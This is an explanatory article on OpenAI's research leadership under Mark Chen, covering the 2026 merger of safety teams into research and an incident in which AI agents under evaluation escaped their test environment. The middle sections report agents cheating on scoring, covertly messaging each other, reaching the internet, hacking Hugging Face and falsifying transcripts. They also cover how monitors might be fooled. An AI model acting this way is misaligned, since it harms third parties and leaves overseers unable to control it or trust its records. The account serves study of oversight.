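Altman wrote that the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably". Murati had told him that morning, and he said it then made sense to announce all three departures together and hand over to new leaders at once. He conceded that the change was abrupt. OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at the time. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams after*, noted that Brockman was on sabbatical and that John Schulman, another co-founder, had left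 for Anthropic the month before.

Altman said the long-term plan had been for Chen to succeed McGrew "someday", though it happened sooner than expected. Chen became senior vice president of research, working in partnership with Pachocki, and McGrew stayed for two months to help them. Altman also made Achiam head of mission alignment, a new post responsible for keeping the whole company true to its mission. Chen, Pachocki and Achiam would all report directly to Altman.

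## How has Mark Chen run research, and what has he said about safety?

Mark Chen worked in trading for six years before he joined OpenAI as a research scientist in 2018. He worked on Image GPT, which used the approach behind GPT-2 to predict pixels instead of words, and on the image generator DALL-E. He also led the development of Codex, which writes computer code. He was head of frontiers research before he succeeded McGrew in September 2024.

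Altman announced Chen's promotion to chief research officer in March 2025, writing on OpenAI's site that Chen would make sure the company continued to "push the frontier in capability and safety". Chen's responsibility for safety can conflict with Altman's wish for faster products, because a safety test that finds a problem usually delays a launch. An undated biography from the chip designer Arm lists alignment among the areas Chen oversees, along with language models and reinforcement learning, so he was probably responsible for some safety research before the safety teams moved under him in 2026.

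### Deciding what gets compute

Chen runs research mainly through the project ranking he described to Core Memory in December 2025. Two months later, he defended OpenAI against the Financial Times report that it was starving long-term research of resources. The complaint was not about safety teams, but research on controlling systems that don't exist yet is also long-term work that isn't tied to a product, so it is exposed to the same pressure.

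The pressure is greater if more compute reliably produces better models. Chen still believed in June 2026 that it does, according to the notes for Latent Space's podcast episode *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). For someone with that view, assigning chips to safety means giving up a fairly predictable amount of capability.

### What he said about safety in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. On a podcast episode released on 1 July (OpenAI, 2025), Chen and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, discussed the incident and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Amodei had helped to develop. If training rewards answers that people like, a model can learn to please them instead of informing them.

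Later that month, MIT Technology Review asked Chen and Pachocki what had become of the superalignment team. Chen said many of the departures were personal decisions, and that a field sometimes moves in a direction that no longer suits a researcher's work. Both men said alignment was now part of OpenAI's core business rather than the concern of one team. Their answer didn't address Leike's complaint about compute, but it did set out the idea behind the reorganisation Chen carried out a year later, that the people who build the models should also make them safe.

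On 7 August, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, Chen returned to the subject of flattery by AI models. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), he presented growth in daily users as a lagging indicator and a risk, and said OpenAI avoided measures of engagement that would favour flattery over accuracy. A product team that chases daily use may get it from a model that tells people what they want to hear, which is reward hacking at the level of a company. How far OpenAI kept to this policy when user numbers were disappointing is a separate question.

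### The July 2026 merger of safety and research

In a July 2026 memo, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. The same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Maxwell Zeff, who saw the memo, reported the order of events for Wired but not Heidecke's reason for leaving.

Chen's reason was that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", because it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened too. That week OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

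There is a good case for the merger, because a safety team outside research tends to see a model late, when the expensive training is over and the launch date is close. The team can then recommend a filter or a delay, but it can't easily change what the model has learned. Many safety problems begin in training, when researchers decide which behaviour to reward. If Glaese's staff help to design those rewards, they can prevent bad behaviour instead of discovering it in a test. Glaese had also led alignment, so Chen gave the safety teams to someone who already knew the subject.

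The argument against this arrangement is that it makes the safety teams less independent. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in a small newsletter, points out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. An objection to a launch therefore goes up to the executive responsible for producing the next model. Chen's memo illustrates the problem, perhaps unintentionally. In it, he treated faster training and shorter release cycles as conditions to which safety had to adapt, although he is one of the people who set them.

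Safety may not have been very independent before the merger. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. If Heidecke's post was still outside the research hierarchy, Chen's merger removed one of the last senior safety posts outside it.

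Chen promised safety staff a "more direct role," which is less than a veto. It matters a good deal whether Glaese can stop a training run or a launch when Chen wants to continue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test environment was supposed to keep the AI agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They broke in mainly to learn how the test would be scored. About 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the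 report with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) compares their behaviour with the boat that circled for points in the old racing game.

Wired reported Chen's memo about the merger on Friday 10 July, and the next day OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, so the merger was not a response to it. The earliest missed warnings also came before the merger, so they are poor evidence against the new structure and, if anything, show serious gaps in the old one.

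### Were the hacks one cluster of accidents?

Chen gave his fullest defence in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 30 September. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, reports that he rejected the suggestion that OpenAI was on the defensive. He said the hacks were accidents during tests of experimental models. He also said the known cases all belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, which led to the Hugging Face attack and involved the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped.

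The August reports support part of this. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One unreleased model drove most of the later attack. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts its share of the agents at 95%. The Australian government's complaint that OpenAI took 84 days to report a breach of the national health-care system also fits Chen's dates fairly well. For 84 days to have passed by 30 September, the breach must have happened by 8 July.

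"Accidents" is harder to accept without qualification, because OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. Jackson and Ford report that another team found related evidence on 27 June while following up an automated alert. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. Staff closed some of the holes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

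OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders who handled the July outage had not known about the message board, and that some early signs should have triggered a response sooner. Chen described this kind of coordination failure in his memo, and it is the best evidence for his merger. It also shows a risk of making safety everyone's job, since the people who noticed the problem could not act on it.

Flawed tests were only part of the cause. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Changing the test removes the occasion for this behaviour but not the agents' tendency towards it.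 OpenAI plainly knew this in August, because it was already changing its training to reward agents that stop safely or report that a task is broken. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family OpenAI had launched that same week, repeated one of the experimental model's attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Two pieces of news from the time of the interview weaken the claim further. On the day Chen spoke to the magazine, OpenAI disclosed another escape, in which agents reached the public internet when they weren't supposed to. It was the first since the company took preventive measures, so it falls outside a cluster in May and June. OpenAI was also still reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January, so Chen could say that the cases found so far were connected but couldn't rule out others.

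METR's investigation is good independent evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but not of whether Chen's fixes work. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's repairs. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. The company could remove non-public information from their text, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

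### Is all training now monitored?

Chen also told the magazine that OpenAI now monitored all training runs, not only released models. The rule OpenAI published in August was narrower. It required automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have widened the rule during September, or Chen may have simplified it. The difference matters less for the largest models, which the August rule already covered when they used tools.

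His answer also leaves out evaluations, where the gap in monitoring was worst. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it was not monitoring the evaluations from which the agents broke out. The August rule covers evaluations, so the published policy is more reassuring on this point than Chen's answer.

Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI ran its current monitors over the old records and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test had the benefit of hindsight, because OpenAI had by then taught the monitors to recognise this behaviour. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a monitor that relies on the same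 records could be fooled too.

The New York Times reported that some employees warned executives, including Greg Brockman, months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. In the reply quoted or paraphrased by Newsroom America, the company said it continued to improve its security and recognised a need to move faster, but did not deny the claim. The summary names only Brockman among the executives, so it doesn't show whether the warnings reached Chen, though as head of research he was responsible for the training runs either way. Holmes, Drew and Efrati report in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* that the attack unsettled more of the staff.

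OpenAI also changed who must act on an alert. Under the August rules, it expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the release on 9 November of Control Room, a related tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

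### How much compute moved to safety?

Chen said OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. Chen's statement is the only source for that figure, because the company gave no number when it promised "significantly more" compute for monitoring in August, and METR did not examine the question.

If the figure is accurate, it is a large transfer of compute, several times the 1% to 2% that members of the superalignment team said they had received. But the two figures don't measure the same thing. The new figure includes monitoring, which partly requires continuous compute, and more of it as OpenAI trains more models. A company could use 8% of its compute to watch its agents and almost none to find out why they misbehave. Chen didn't say, at least in the summary, how the compute is divided between the two, which would be better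 evidence of his priorities than the total.

### How far OpenAI should slow down

The magazine took its headline from Chen's remark, "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot." He said OpenAI would not move far from the frontier and aimed to set a norm for the industry. He expected open-source models to match the abilities of the Hugging Face agents, and thought the world had to prepare for people who would deliberately misalign such models. He argued that OpenAI's survival was important because it cares deeply about alignment. He also rejected the idea that humanity must accept some probability of existential risk.

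This is close to what Amodei told Wiblin in 2017, and it has the same weakness, because any laboratory that thinks well of itself can say it. Chen does have a better reason for urgency than Amodei had then, because the attack showed what such agents can do, but the agents were OpenAI's own. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had also called for slower development by the time he spoke. If they meant it, OpenAI should have less to lose by holding back.

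OpenAI did slow down somewhat. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The weekend before the interview appeared, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, and a spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that Chen was not defending speed regardless of the risk, and they are consistent with his position, since a laboratory can stop for some weeks without falling far behind.

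In an essay in early September, Pachocki had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He agreed that the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, but wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Chen focused instead on what OpenAI would lose by falling behind.

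The two positions are compatible if Pachocki wants every company to slow down and Chen is refusing to do it alone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry in November. He suggested using perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. A figure OpenAI released on the same day as his September essay makes the need for such an agreement easier to see. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By that measure, people now do less than a quarter of the work in the organisation Chen runs.
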